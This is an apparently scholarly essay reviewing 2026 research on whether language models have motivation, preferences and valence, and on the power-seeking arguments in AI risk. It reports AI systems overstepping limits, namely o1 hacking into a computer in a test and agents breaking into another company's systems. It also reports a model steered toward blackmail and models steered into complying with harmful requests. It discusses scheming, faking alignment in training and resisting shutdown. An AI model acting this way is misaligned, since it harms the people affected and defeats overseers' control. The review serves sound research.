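*Motivation in Large Language Models* gives more support to the idea that models have something like motivation. The five models it tested rated, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, and their ratings were consistent when they were asked again. In separate conversations, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. Their ratings also correlated with the quality of their work (.33 to .41) and with how much effort a judge saw in it (.31 to .44).

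These correlations are across different tasks, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only what was at stake. Models gave low ratings to tasks like counting from one to a billion, which no model could do well however much it wanted to. Their ratings reflected how able they felt as well as how interested they were. Anyone who knew which tasks suit a language model could predict both its ratings and its results, so the correlations don't show that motivation improved the work.

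The researchers also added sentences to the prompts to raise or lower motivation. A promise of $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task, and sentences that described a task as futile or meaningless made them do it worse. But one of those sentences included the words "no point in trying hard", which is very close to an instruction not to try. Sentences meant to raise motivation increased the ratings but had mixed effects on the work.

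The ratings may come partly from text about people in the models' training data. They correlated at .47 with human participants' estimates of how motivated a typical person would be. They were high even for volunteering at an animal shelter, which the models can't do. Overlap in training data could also help explain why Wang and colleagues found similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks in all 20 models they studied.

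There is better evidence that a model's choices can predict its other choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of patients. For each patient, the models estimated the probability of an illness, and separately either made a diagnosis or deferred the decision. Yamin and colleagues then worked out how much weight the models seemed to give each kind of mistake.

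For example, suppose a model treats a missed illness as costing 5, a false alarm as costing 1 and a deferral as costing 0.5. If it thinks a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, the expected costs are:

- Diagnose the illness: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- Rule it out: 0.2 × 5 = 1.0
- Defer: 0.5

One can estimate a model's costs by working backward from many of its decisions about whether to defer. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the costs inferred this way matched 82% of its decisions, while the costs it reported matched only 24%. The gap was much smaller for Llama 4 Scout, at 61% against 55%, and it almost disappeared when the model reported its costs for a particular patient.

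Yamin and colleagues chose the inferred costs to fit the models' decisions, so some match between the two was expected. Some models also deferred almost every time, which makes their decisions easy to match. A harder test was to predict what would happen when a prompt told the models to use different costs. The improvement predicted from the inferred costs correlated with the actual improvement at .56. So preferences inferred from choices did help to predict behavior in a new situation, though the models were still choosing among the same three options. The experiment did not test whether a model would work harder to avoid the mistakes to which it assigned high costs.

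### How much depends on the question

Some of the gap between what models say and what they choose comes from how researchers question them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They then checked each model's answers against its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas.

When the models had to pick one of two values, the match varied a lot from model to model. For one large Llama model, the correlation was only about .2. It rose to about .7 when Mahajan and colleagues let the models answer that two values were equal or that it depended, and left those answers out of the ranking. This was presumably because the remaining comparisons were the ones on which the model had a definite preference. But when the models could also give such answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for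 many of them, because they picked a value so rarely that there was little left to rank.

These correlations depend so much on the options that no single one should be taken as the gap between a model's words and its choices. In the abstract comparisons, between 48% and 100% of a model's answers were noncommittal when it could give such answers. Forcing a choice can therefore make a faint leaning look like a preference. Mazeika and colleagues had similarly noticed that GPT-4o often picked whichever option was labeled "A" when it had no clear preference, so they averaged over both orders and treated such cases as indifference.

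This is also a reason to be careful with Zhou and Ackerman's null result. Their high- and low-ranked outcomes were far apart, so the models probably weren't indifferent between them. But a model could pick the same outcome every time when forced to choose and still answer "it depends" when allowed to. An obvious next step would be to repeat the competition using only preferences that a model expresses when it is free to express none.

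### No desires, narrow desires or hidden ones

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences are not desires that motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal. That is the simplest explanation of their results for the models and tasks they tested. Even the action theory requires more than a disposition that appears only when someone asks you to choose. But their result covers only one set of preferences, and the models might still want something that wasn't on the list, such as to do what the user asks.

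Alternatively, the preferences might be desires with narrow effects, which influence what a model recommends or refuses but not how hard it works. We shouldn't rule this out because it would be odd in a person, since "wanting" can occur without "liking" in animals. The refusals that Slama and colleagues recorded are the best evidence for it, and Model C is the best example. Whether such a state counts as a desire depends partly on one's theory, but either way it would be risky to infer how hard a model will work from what it chooses.

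Finally, the models might have desires that don't show in their work. Developers train models to do every task well, whoever benefits, and this training might overwhelm any preference about the outcome. The models wrote better when the prompt asked them to, so they weren't already doing their best. But perhaps training has taught them to adjust their work to instructions and disregard rewards. Similarly, a professional translator who prefers poems to contracts may translate both with equal care.

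Zhou and Ackerman's sponsor existed only in words, and other experiments suggest that models often do disregard rewards that are only described to them. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), promises of money had no reliable effect on how well models did tasks of the kind economists use to measure human effort. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that incentives had little effect when they only restated a goal the model already had. It distinguishes such incentives from those built into the task, such as a penalty subtracted from the model's score.

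Verbal incentives sometimes do work, however. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna labelled people's occupations from texts and could answer that there was not enough information. Adding a sentence that offered money for definite answers raised the share of unsupported guesses from 17.0% to 29.3%. But the offer also indicated which kind of answer the user wanted, so this may be another case of following instructions.

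It matters for safety whether the desires are hidden or absent. As Slama and colleagues point out, preferences that training merely suppresses could still emerge in ambiguous situations, or in models with weaker training of this kind. An experiment to find out could use an invented charity, so that a model has no earlier impression of it:

1. Train one copy of a model to choose outcomes that benefit the charity, without rewarding it for anything else. Mazeika and colleagues have already changed a model's choices by training, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to show a chosen tolerance for risk.
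2. Train a second copy to work harder on some tasks when the charity would benefit. This copy is a check on the method. If it doesn't also try harder on new tasks, a null result for the other copy means little.
3. Make versions of both copies with more and less training to do every task well.
4. Give them all new tasks in which success triggers a real donation that they can verify, and let them decide when to stop working. Record their choices and refusals, the quality of their work and how long they persist.
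5. Vary the size of the donation. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a similar method, with seven versions of each outcome from weakest to strongest. If the donation motivates a model, a larger one should usually have more effect.

If the first copy chooses the charity but otherwise behaves as before, its preference is not much like a desire. If it also refuses tasks that would harm the charity but never works harder for it, its preference is real but narrow. If it works harder only in the versions with less training to do every task well, that training was hiding the effect. Researchers should then run the same comparison on preferences that models acquired without anyone intending it, because preferences that researchers instilled may work differently.

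## What internal states lie behind a model's choices

If training has only taught a model not to act on a preference, some trace of the preference may remain. Researchers with a copy of the model can look for that trace in its internal activity while it chooses.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe, like the one used to reconstruct the Othello board, is a formula that estimates something from those numbers, such as how likely the model is to choose a task. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights to many examples and then check the formula on new ones.

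Suppose a model had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the fitted weights were 0.5, 1 and 2. Then:

Score = (0.5 × 2) + (1 × −1) + (2 × 0.5) = 1.0

The weights also define a direction in which the activations can change. To steer a model, researchers shift its activations along such a direction while it runs and see whether its behavior changes. In this example, adding a fifth of each weight to the corresponding activation would change the activations to 2.1, −0.8 and 0.9 and raise the score to 2.05.

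A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so steering is useful for testing whether that information affects the model's choices. Similarly, you can estimate how worn a car's engine is from its odometer, even though winding the odometer back wouldn't repair the engine.

### A direction that tracks preference

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a preference direction in two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which ranged from math problems to harmful requests, and used the choices to estimate each task's utility. They then showed the model one task at a time and trained a probe to predict the task's utility from the activations at the end of the request. The predictions correlated with the utilities at .87 for Gemma and .94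 for Qwen on new tasks, and at .83 and .87 on topics left out of the probe's training.

A probe might predict a model's choices just by recognizing kinds of task. If Gemma likes math, a probe that detects math will predict that it chooses math tasks, without detecting anything like a preference. So Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences with prompts such as "you adore cheese". The probe's scores for tasks about cheese then moved with the model's choices, at a correlation of about .95.

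They also told the models to play an evil character. The probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points higher than harmful ones on the same topics when Gemma was the default assistant, but 1.15 points lower when it played the evil character. A similar probe that used a separate text-reading program instead of Gemma still scored the harmless tasks higher, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the reversal.

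The evil character's preferences were only weakly opposed to the assistant's, with a correlation of −.15 between the two sets of utilities. The probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil character's utilities at +.24, which is better than assuming that the character shares the assistant's tastes, but still poor. For some other characters, the probe doesn't transfer. In an earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Gilg found a correlation of −.16 for a sadist, although a probe trained on a villain predicted the sadist's preferences at .68. In Qwen, transfer between the assistant and a version trained to be a sadist was close to zero. Gilg and colleagues called the representation "largely shared across personas" in a conference abstract, but they now claim only that some preference information transfers, which fits these numbers better.

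Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma's choices by adding the preference direction to the activations for one of two task descriptions and subtracting it from those for the other. Depending on which way they steered, Gemma chose a given task about 1% or about 99% of the time. Random directions had no effect. The same direction also worked when Gemma played any of six other characters, changing how often it chose a given task from about 5% to about 95% on average. Nothing similar happened in Qwen, so the effect may be specific to Gemma.

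### Cause or record

Schroeder looked for a single state that causes most of the marks of desire. The preference direction in Gemma has some of the effects such a state would have. Steering along this direction changes the model's choices and can make the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In Gilg's earlier work, steering also raised the ratings Gemma gave to tasks, from mostly "bad" to somewhere between "neutral" and "good".

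However, as Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?*, removing the direction left Gemma's ordinary choices essentially unchanged, whereas the rats that lost their dopamine neurons stopped seeking food. So even if manipulating the direction can change Gemma's choices, Gemma may not need it to make them. Gemma may also keep the same information in several places, since Gilg and colleagues found several unrelated directions that predict its preferences. If so, removing all of them might have a bigger effect.

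Alternatively, the direction may record what the current character prefers. A model trained to predict text needs to keep track of what people in the text like. In the earlier report, a probe on Gemma before it was trained to be an assistant still predicted the assistant's preferences at .63. In slides for *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin therefore attributes the result more to modeling characters than to reinforcement learning.

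A record can also affect behavior. If you changed an actor's notes on what a character likes, the actor would play the character differently but keep the same desires. Schroeder was looking for desires like the actor's own, not the character's. Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference underlying all of Gemma's characters and found no clear sign of one.

Neither interpretation implies that the direction affects effort. To test whether it does, one could repeat Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition while steering Gemma to prefer the sponsor's cause. If Gemma then wrote better from the same prompt, the direction would look much more like a desire.

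### Maps and plans in a maze

Reaching a goal usually takes many steps, and a model can fail because it represents its own position incorrectly. Arghal and colleagues therefore examined whether GPT-OSS-20B's moves through their mazes made sense given its apparent beliefs. They tried to decode, from its activations just before it began reasoning, whether it represented each square as a wall, an open space, the goal or its own position.

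In mazes of 11 by 11 squares, a simple weighted sum identified only 39% of the squares correctly, while a more flexible probe identified about 76%. The resulting maps placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even in the largest mazes, but missed many of the walls.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. The model made one of these moves 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 57.9% would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from a poor map rather than a weak commitment to the goal. Some of these matches must be luck, however, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid. In the most maze-like grids, which have only one route to the goal, 37.4% of the wrong moves matched the decoded map.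 The model's moves were right in the real maze about 87% of the time, more often than on the decoded map, so the model probably had information that the probe missed.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned, and 42% of the time using earlier ones. The earlier activations were better for predicting five moves in a row, but the probe still got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get 0.1%, which is a weak baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. The map's accuracy also fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. The model seems to go from a rough picture of the whole route to a decision about the next step.

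To test whether the map guides the moves, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the activations with ones from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, didn't change the moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either for the text of the maze or just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about the text is much like giving it a different maze, so this doesn't identify which internal state guides the moves.

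As with the Othello network, a record of where things are doesn't show that the model wants to get anywhere. The model's behavior and the probe results agree fairly well about where it is heading. They don't explain why it moves toward useless keys, because the map probe had no category for keys and couldn't show whether the model was treating one as a second goal.

### Emotion, pleasure and welfare

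If something like pleasure guided a model's choices, the model would have a version of the valence that Carruthers considers central to desire. Williams reviews three attempts from 2026 to find such a state. All three concern functional valence, so they leave open whether the model feels anything.

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic recorded the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. By comparing the stories, they found a direction in the activations for each emotion. The main axis along which these directions differed correlated at .81 with how pleasant people judge the emotions to be. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the activations shifted along this axis as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Steering the model along the emotion directions changes its preferences, according to *Functional Emotion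 Without Character* (2026), and steering it toward desperation made it more likely to resort to blackmail in a test. But steering it toward either happiness or sadness made blackmail less likely, so pleasantness alone can't explain the effect on blackmail.

Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety relied mainly on models' self-reports. In *AI Wellbeing* (not the 2025 paper of the same title about the Valentine's Day party), they gave models pairs of conversations as though the models had taken part in them, and asked which had made them happier. They also asked models to rate single conversations from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two measures correlated at .47 on average, and they agreed more in more capable models. On the scale that Ren and colleagues built from such comparisons, coding scored +0.70 and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules scored −1.63. When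 models had a tool for ending conversations, they tended to use it more in low-scoring ones, though this was much clearer in some models than in others.

Ren and colleagues then created images that models would choose over almost anything else. Ren told Fortune (2026) that they had optimized the images only for choice, but the images also raised the models' reported happiness and made the models less likely to end a conversation. If these marks had a common cause, you would expect them to change together even when researchers targeted only one. But models describe the images, which look like noise to people, as kittens and smiling faces, and a text the researchers made in a similar way mentions warm sunlight and laughing friends. A model that had learned to respond cheerfully to cheerful things might show the same effects.

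In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov started with reward rather than words about feelings. They trained models on a maze of emojis chosen to have no emotional meaning, where one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. The directions they found for reward and penalty in the models' activations were nearly opposite. On tasks unrelated to the maze, steering toward the penalty direction made models refuse more requests, lose confidence in their answers and get stuck in loops of self-correction.

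This worked even in models that had never been in the maze, so reward training seems to have used a direction that already existed. The effects also largely remained when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training, which suggests that the effects don't depend on reward in particular. The new axis had a similarity of .12 to the pleasantness axis from the work on emotions, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. That is small, but two random directions among thousands of activations would usually score even closer to 0.

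### What else these states could be

Williams accepts that these internal states respond to situations in an orderly way and vary in strength, but so do several states that aren't valence. A preference can direct a model toward something without being pleasant or unpleasant. You can judge that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000 without feeling ten times worse, and an actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain.

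Each of the three studies is open to at least one of these interpretations. Sofroniew and colleagues found that models use the same representations for the emotions of the assistant, the user and people in stories, as you would expect if the representations were beliefs about emotions. Ren and colleagues asked models which conversation made them happier, which implies that they can be happy and may lead them to play along. A model that had learned which topics are inappropriate might also end conversations about those topics and say that the conversations made it sad. Han and colleagues describe their axis as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the system's goals. A calm chess player makes such estimates without much pleasure or displeasure, and people are often most anxious when they are close to getting what they want.

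Shared representations are weaker evidence against valence than they may seem, because people probably also use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and for other people's, as Williams acknowledges. But we lack evidence of anything that sets the model's own case apart.

Williams proposes four tests:

- **Painkillers.** Let a model press buttons that push its activations up or down the supposed valence axis, without telling it which button does what. If the axis is valence, the model should go back to the button that pushes them up, especially when it starts from a low point.
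- **Learning.** Put an untrained model in the emoji maze and, instead of rewarding it, steer it up or down the axis after each move. See whether it gets better at the maze and stays better for a while after the steering stops.
- **Character.** Steer a model toward being a philosopher or a real estate agent. If its apparent pleasure in abstract debate changes to suit the character, that favors role-play.
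- **Ambiguity.** Animals in a bad state tend to treat an ambiguous signal as bad news. Steer a model down the axis and see whether it interprets ambiguous text more gloomily.

The learning test is the most relevant to the reward theory of desire. If a model with fixed weights learned only from changes along an internal axis, that axis would do much of what Arpaly and Schroeder think makes something a reward. The character test is harder to interpret because mental states might belong to the character rather than the model. In that case, a philosopher character's pleasure in debate could be real even though it disappeared when the model switched to playing a real estate agent.

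### Switching off a bad state

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran something close to the painkiller test. They built a valence direction from short first-person passages about states such as contentment and dread, and used it to steer OLMo-2-32B without telling the model what the "adjustment" did. The model had one tool that cleared the steering and another that applied it.

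OLMo cleared strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 21% at half the strength, about 7% for random directions and no more than 5% for positive steering. In one case, it cleared the steering in the same turn in which it wrote that it had no personal experiences. But it showed little tendency to seek positive states. After strong positive steering, it turned the steering back on at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations. Without any prior steering, it turned it on in 10%, and the difference could easily be chance.

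The model seems to get rid of the negative state without seeking the positive one. But it wrote text between decisions, so it may have been reacting to its own gloomy sentences. Williams's version of the test would rule this out by having the model decide before it writes anything.

Another of Berg and Kaiser's experiments avoids the problem. Models wrote short passages about two made-up places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", with no steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished text through the model again, steering it only during the passages about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. The words were the same in every condition, so only the activations the model had stored while reading could affect its answer. Five of seven models leaned toward the steered zone if the steering had been positive and away from it if negative, and stronger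 steering had a bigger effect. In OLMo, the effect was nearly absent before post-training and appeared mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

This is good evidence that a hidden state can affect choice, but it doesn't show that the state is the model's own. Berg and Kaiser changed the passages so that someone called Maya visited the zones. In the three models they tested, steering during Maya's visits affected the model's choice about as much as steering during its own, with ratios from 0.99 to 1.08. The steering also changed what models predicted for Sam, who had never been to either zone. It seems to make the models treat a zone as good or bad, almost regardless of who went there. *The Pain Axis* (2026) may be an exception. According to Berg and Kaiser, it reports a direction across 25 models that responds to harm aimed at the model and not to harm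 aimed at the user.

### Linking choice, valence and planning

The best evidence about preference and the best evidence about valence come from different models. Gilg and colleagues could control which tasks Gemma-3-27B chose. But when Berg and Kaiser asked models which zone they would continue in, Gemma was one of two models that showed no robust effect. When they combined this question with one about which zone to avoid, the valence direction had a larger effect than any random direction in all seven models, though the effect in Gemma shrank at the highest doses. So the direction that controls Gemma's choices may have little to do with valence. Measuring both directions in the same model, and checking whether steering along one changes the activations along the other, would help settle this.

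The connection to planning is weaker. Arghal and colleagues could read part of a plan from GPT-OSS-20B but couldn't redirect the model by changing a single layer. Han and colleagues came closer to showing a link when they produced self-correction loops, in which models interrupted reasoning that had been going well. These loops affect whether a model sticks with what it is doing, but not which outcome it is trying to reach.

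A more direct test would use a maze with two goal squares. Researchers could steer a model to prefer one square, then let it choose which to head for. If the same state drives both preference and planning, the route that a probe reads from the activations should turn toward that square before the model makes its first move. The model should also look for another way there if a wall blocks its path. If it names the square as its favorite but its route stays the same, the state controls what the model chooses when asked, but not where it goes.

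## Which kind of wanting the arguments about AI risk need

People who worry about advanced AI care more about where a system goes than about which square it calls its favorite. Their standard argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Some of these goals will differ from ours.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to keep people from shutting it down.
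4. So some capable systems will seek power over people.

The third step is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reasons to seek the same means. A robot can't fetch coffee or prove theorems once someone has switched it off, so either goal gives it a reason to stay switched on.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives a more careful version of the argument, with six premises. By 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents, and they will have strong incentives to do so. Agents that do what we intend will be much harder to build than agents that don't but still look attractive to deploy. Some of the latter will seek power, they will gain so much that people permanently lose control, and this will be a catastrophe.

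None of these steps mentions pleasure or longing. Each needs something else:

| Step | What the system must do | What it can lack |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues goals | Choose actions for the outcomes it expects from them | Pleasure in those outcomes |
| Its goals differ from ours | Keep the same goal when the prompt or the setting changes | A felt longing for the goal |
| Power would help | Look far enough ahead for power to be useful | Any liking for power itself |
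| It seeks power | Carry on when people try to stop or retrain it | Learning from reward during use |

Some disputes about desire therefore matter less here than one might expect. On the reward theory, a language model with fixed weights probably wants nothing while people are using it, but it could still carry out a plan to copy itself to another computer. The joyless addict likewise makes elaborate plans to get a drug without liking or valuing it. The action theory comes closest to what the argument needs, but a disposition that lasts for a single conversation could satisfy that theory and would give a system little reason to seek power.

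In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith divides the requirements more finely. A system must be able to plan, and its plans must drive what it does, whereas a novelist can work out how to rob a bank without any tendency to rob one. The system must also stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, consider a plan for gaining power, care at least a little about the outcome, and have enough time. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from hacking into other computers for more processing power, but that would take too long.

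Carlsmith thinks that existing agents meet many of these conditions, and that developers will build agents that meet nearly all of them, because a good AI employee would plan, follow through and care about results. He is less sure how far ahead such systems will look. Companies have little use for one that looks ahead without limit, but they may well want one that can help a business grow over five years. A model could also end up with a long time horizon by accident, for instance if it interpreted "harmless" to include preventing harm in the distant future.

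### When seeking power would pay

Even a system that meets all these conditions may have no good reason to seek power. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who thinks she has a 50% chance of hacking her company's payment system and stealing $10 million. She has to weigh how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to fail.

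Let's make up some values. Keeping her job is worth 60 to her, escaping abroad with the money 100, and failing −50. Breaking the rules costs her 20 either way. Then:

Value of stealing = (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −50) − 20 = 5

She does better to keep her job. If she couldn't fail, stealing would be worth 100 − 20 = 80, and she would do better to steal. If her aversion to breaking the rules counted for 50 instead of 20, she would keep her job even if she couldn't fail, unless she found a way to get the money that bothered her less.

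Much of the older writing on AI risk concerns a hypothetical system so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world easily and by many routes. Carlsmith points out that this greatly simplifies the argument, because the system needn't worry about failure and can probably find a route it doesn't mind taking. It then only has to see some benefit in having taken over, compared with its best alternative. Without such an advantage, the system's other motives matter much more. Carlsmith thinks we may be able to avoid building a single system with that advantage. But he still expects us to reach a point where people stay in control only if AI systems choose not to seek power, or if we succeed in limiting what they can do.

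Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to reach a similar conclusion. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may not help much in predicting what agents will do. One reason is that you can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining near-total power.

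Other researchers have tried to prove that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. A simple version counts possible goals. Suppose that an agent can reach only one outcome if it lets people shut it down, but any of nine others if it doesn't. If each of the ten is equally likely to be its favorite, there is a 90% chance that it will prefer to stay on. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems don't establish what people have used them to support. Developers don't choose goals at random, which is one obvious gap in the simple version. If they train a model on many examples of accepting correction, we can infer little about that model from the share of possible goals that favor staying on.

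### A goal slot or a tangle of habits

Carlsmith states his assumptions in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, which is about models that would behave well in training to gain power later. He says that most discussion of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what we intend, assumes that certain advanced systems "will be well-predicted by treating them as though they are pursuing goals." If such a system wants X and knows that Y will bring X about, we should expect it to do Y.

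Talking about an AI's goals suggests that one part of the system stores a goal and another part works out how to achieve it. Training could then change the goal without changing the part that pursues it. Carlsmith calls this "clean" goal-directedness. In the "messy" kind, what looks like a goal comes from a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb that different situations trigger. He thinks people are somewhere in between. They can work out how to do almost any task they are given, which resembles the clean kind. But they also act on impulse, as when someone who hadn't wanted a cookie walks past the jar and takes one without thinking.

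Messy goals can still be dangerous, since people's goals are messy and some people seek power. But they also make it harder to describe a system that secretly wants something else. Carlsmith imagines two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will interfere however hard he tries. If models are like Bob, one that performs its tasks only as a means to something else may do them worse than a model that likes them, and training may select against it.

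Scheming may also require tidier goals than ordinary work does. A model could be helpful largely out of habit, but to pretend to be helpful, it would have to keep track of whether helping still served its real aim and be ready to stop when it didn't. Carlsmith sets aside whether we should expect goals of this kind. He considers confusion about goal-directedness one of the most likely ways the whole discussion of alignment could have gone wrong.

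In 2024, the machine-learning researchers Belrose and Pope criticized a counting argument in Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming AIs. According to this argument, far more goals would lead a model to fake good behavior in training than to behave well sincerely, so training will probably produce a fake. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Far more networks fit the training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both, yet in practice trained networks often do well on new examples. Belrose and Pope blamed the mistake on the idea that a goal is a real item inside a system. In their view, to describe a system's goals is just to describe patterns in its behavior.

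This is a good objection to the goal slot, which Carlsmith himself regards as an open question. It is weaker against the four-step argument. A heat-seeking missile's pursuit of a plane may be only a pattern in its behavior, but the pilot is in just as much danger. If an AI system's pattern includes getting around people who try to stop it, it doesn't matter whether there is a separate goal inside. The objection does rule out guessing how a model will behave in a new situation by asking which goal it most likely has. We would need evidence about how far the pattern extends.

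### Soares on long tasks

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2023 that being good at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact. He uses "wanting" in what he calls the behaviorist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might begin to. (Soares adapted this example from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky.)

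Soares argues that something always goes wrong in a long project. A system that switched targets after every setback would never finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. He adds that this target needn't be the one developers trained the system to pursue. Humans evolved under selection for having descendants, but they came to want other things, such as good food and friends who admire them, and they invented birth control. If a system capable of solving very hard problems had the wrong target, it would treat anyone who tried to shut it down as another obstacle to remove.

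Yudkowsky and Soares made the case again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the *Resources for Chapter 3* on the book's website, they repeat that by "wants" they mean only that an AI will behave as though it wants things. On another page there, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they are less definite about how hard a task has to be to require such behavior. They say an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without much persistence, by finding a simple drug. They think a cure for aging would take a persistent system that worked out what it needed to know and ran its own experiments.

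They also mention a test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer to get a secret text. A fault had kept the computer from starting, but o1 found a way to start it and made it print the text. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve problems in general, not to hack.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith addresses one of the book's central worries, that AI systems will have motives too alien to be safe. His comparison with the employee suggests that a system with odd motives may still be safe if it likes its harmless options well enough and has no easy way to gain power. Whether this holds depends on how powerful the system is, so the argument is less reassuring about the far more capable systems that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

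Models have become much better at long tasks since the book came out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizons of leading models doubled every four months in METR's original chart, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Doubling every four months would make horizons eight times longer in a year.

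The gains are clearest on tasks whose answers can be checked. Models did worse on METR's tests of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The length of the horizon is also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a measured horizon were 10 hours, the true one could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Horizons in everyday work may be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's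 chart with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Models can clearly do longer tasks than before, even if the exact time horizons are uncertain. If Soares is right, models should now want things considerably more than they did in early 2025, and in his sense of wanting they probably do. An agent working through a long programming task has to deal with failed tests and broken tools, and keep returning to the task.

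Responding to Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that this isn't the kind of wanting that arguments about risk depend on. A model asked to achieve X will find ways around whatever stands between it and X, and it will do the same for Y if asked for Y instead. You can control what such a system "wants" by changing the prompt, while the arguments about risk assume that you can't.

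Soares's defenders answered that a want you can see and change is still a want, and that whether future systems will have wants that are hidden or hard to change is another question. This reply saves his claim by narrowing it. Under the narrower claim, skill at long tasks supports the first step of the standard argument, but the other steps need separate evidence.

METR's time horizons don't provide that evidence, because they measure how much work a model can finish, not how far ahead it cares about results. One of Soares's readers described an agent that works on a six-month project but is rewarded in training only for how sensible each hour's work looks to a reviewer. It might complete the project without ever aiming beyond the next review. Training that rewarded only the finished project would give it more reason to look ahead.

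So far, models' ability to do long tasks seems to have grown faster than any sign of lasting goals. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, models wrote no better when competing for outcomes they ranked high. But agents sometimes remove obstacles that nobody wanted removed, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026.

### Coherence as a pressure toward goals

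An older argument for the first step starts from consistency. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It then has A again but is $3 poorer. A capable system would presumably avoid such losses. Decision theorists have proved that a system whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. On this argument, capable systems will therefore pursue goals.

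In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that being coherent doesn't imply seeking power, because any behavior maximizes *some* utility function. A robot that only ever twitches maximizes a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. The robot is perfectly coherent but has no use for power. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness has the same problem.

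Shah thinks describing a system as goal-directed should help us predict what it will do in new circumstances. He compares two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe. One searches ahead for the best move, and the other looks up its moves in a table. You couldn't tell them apart in an ordinary game. But if you changed the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program would still play perfectly and the second would play terribly. An attempt to switch off an AI system may also be a new circumstance for it, so we need to know which program it resembles.

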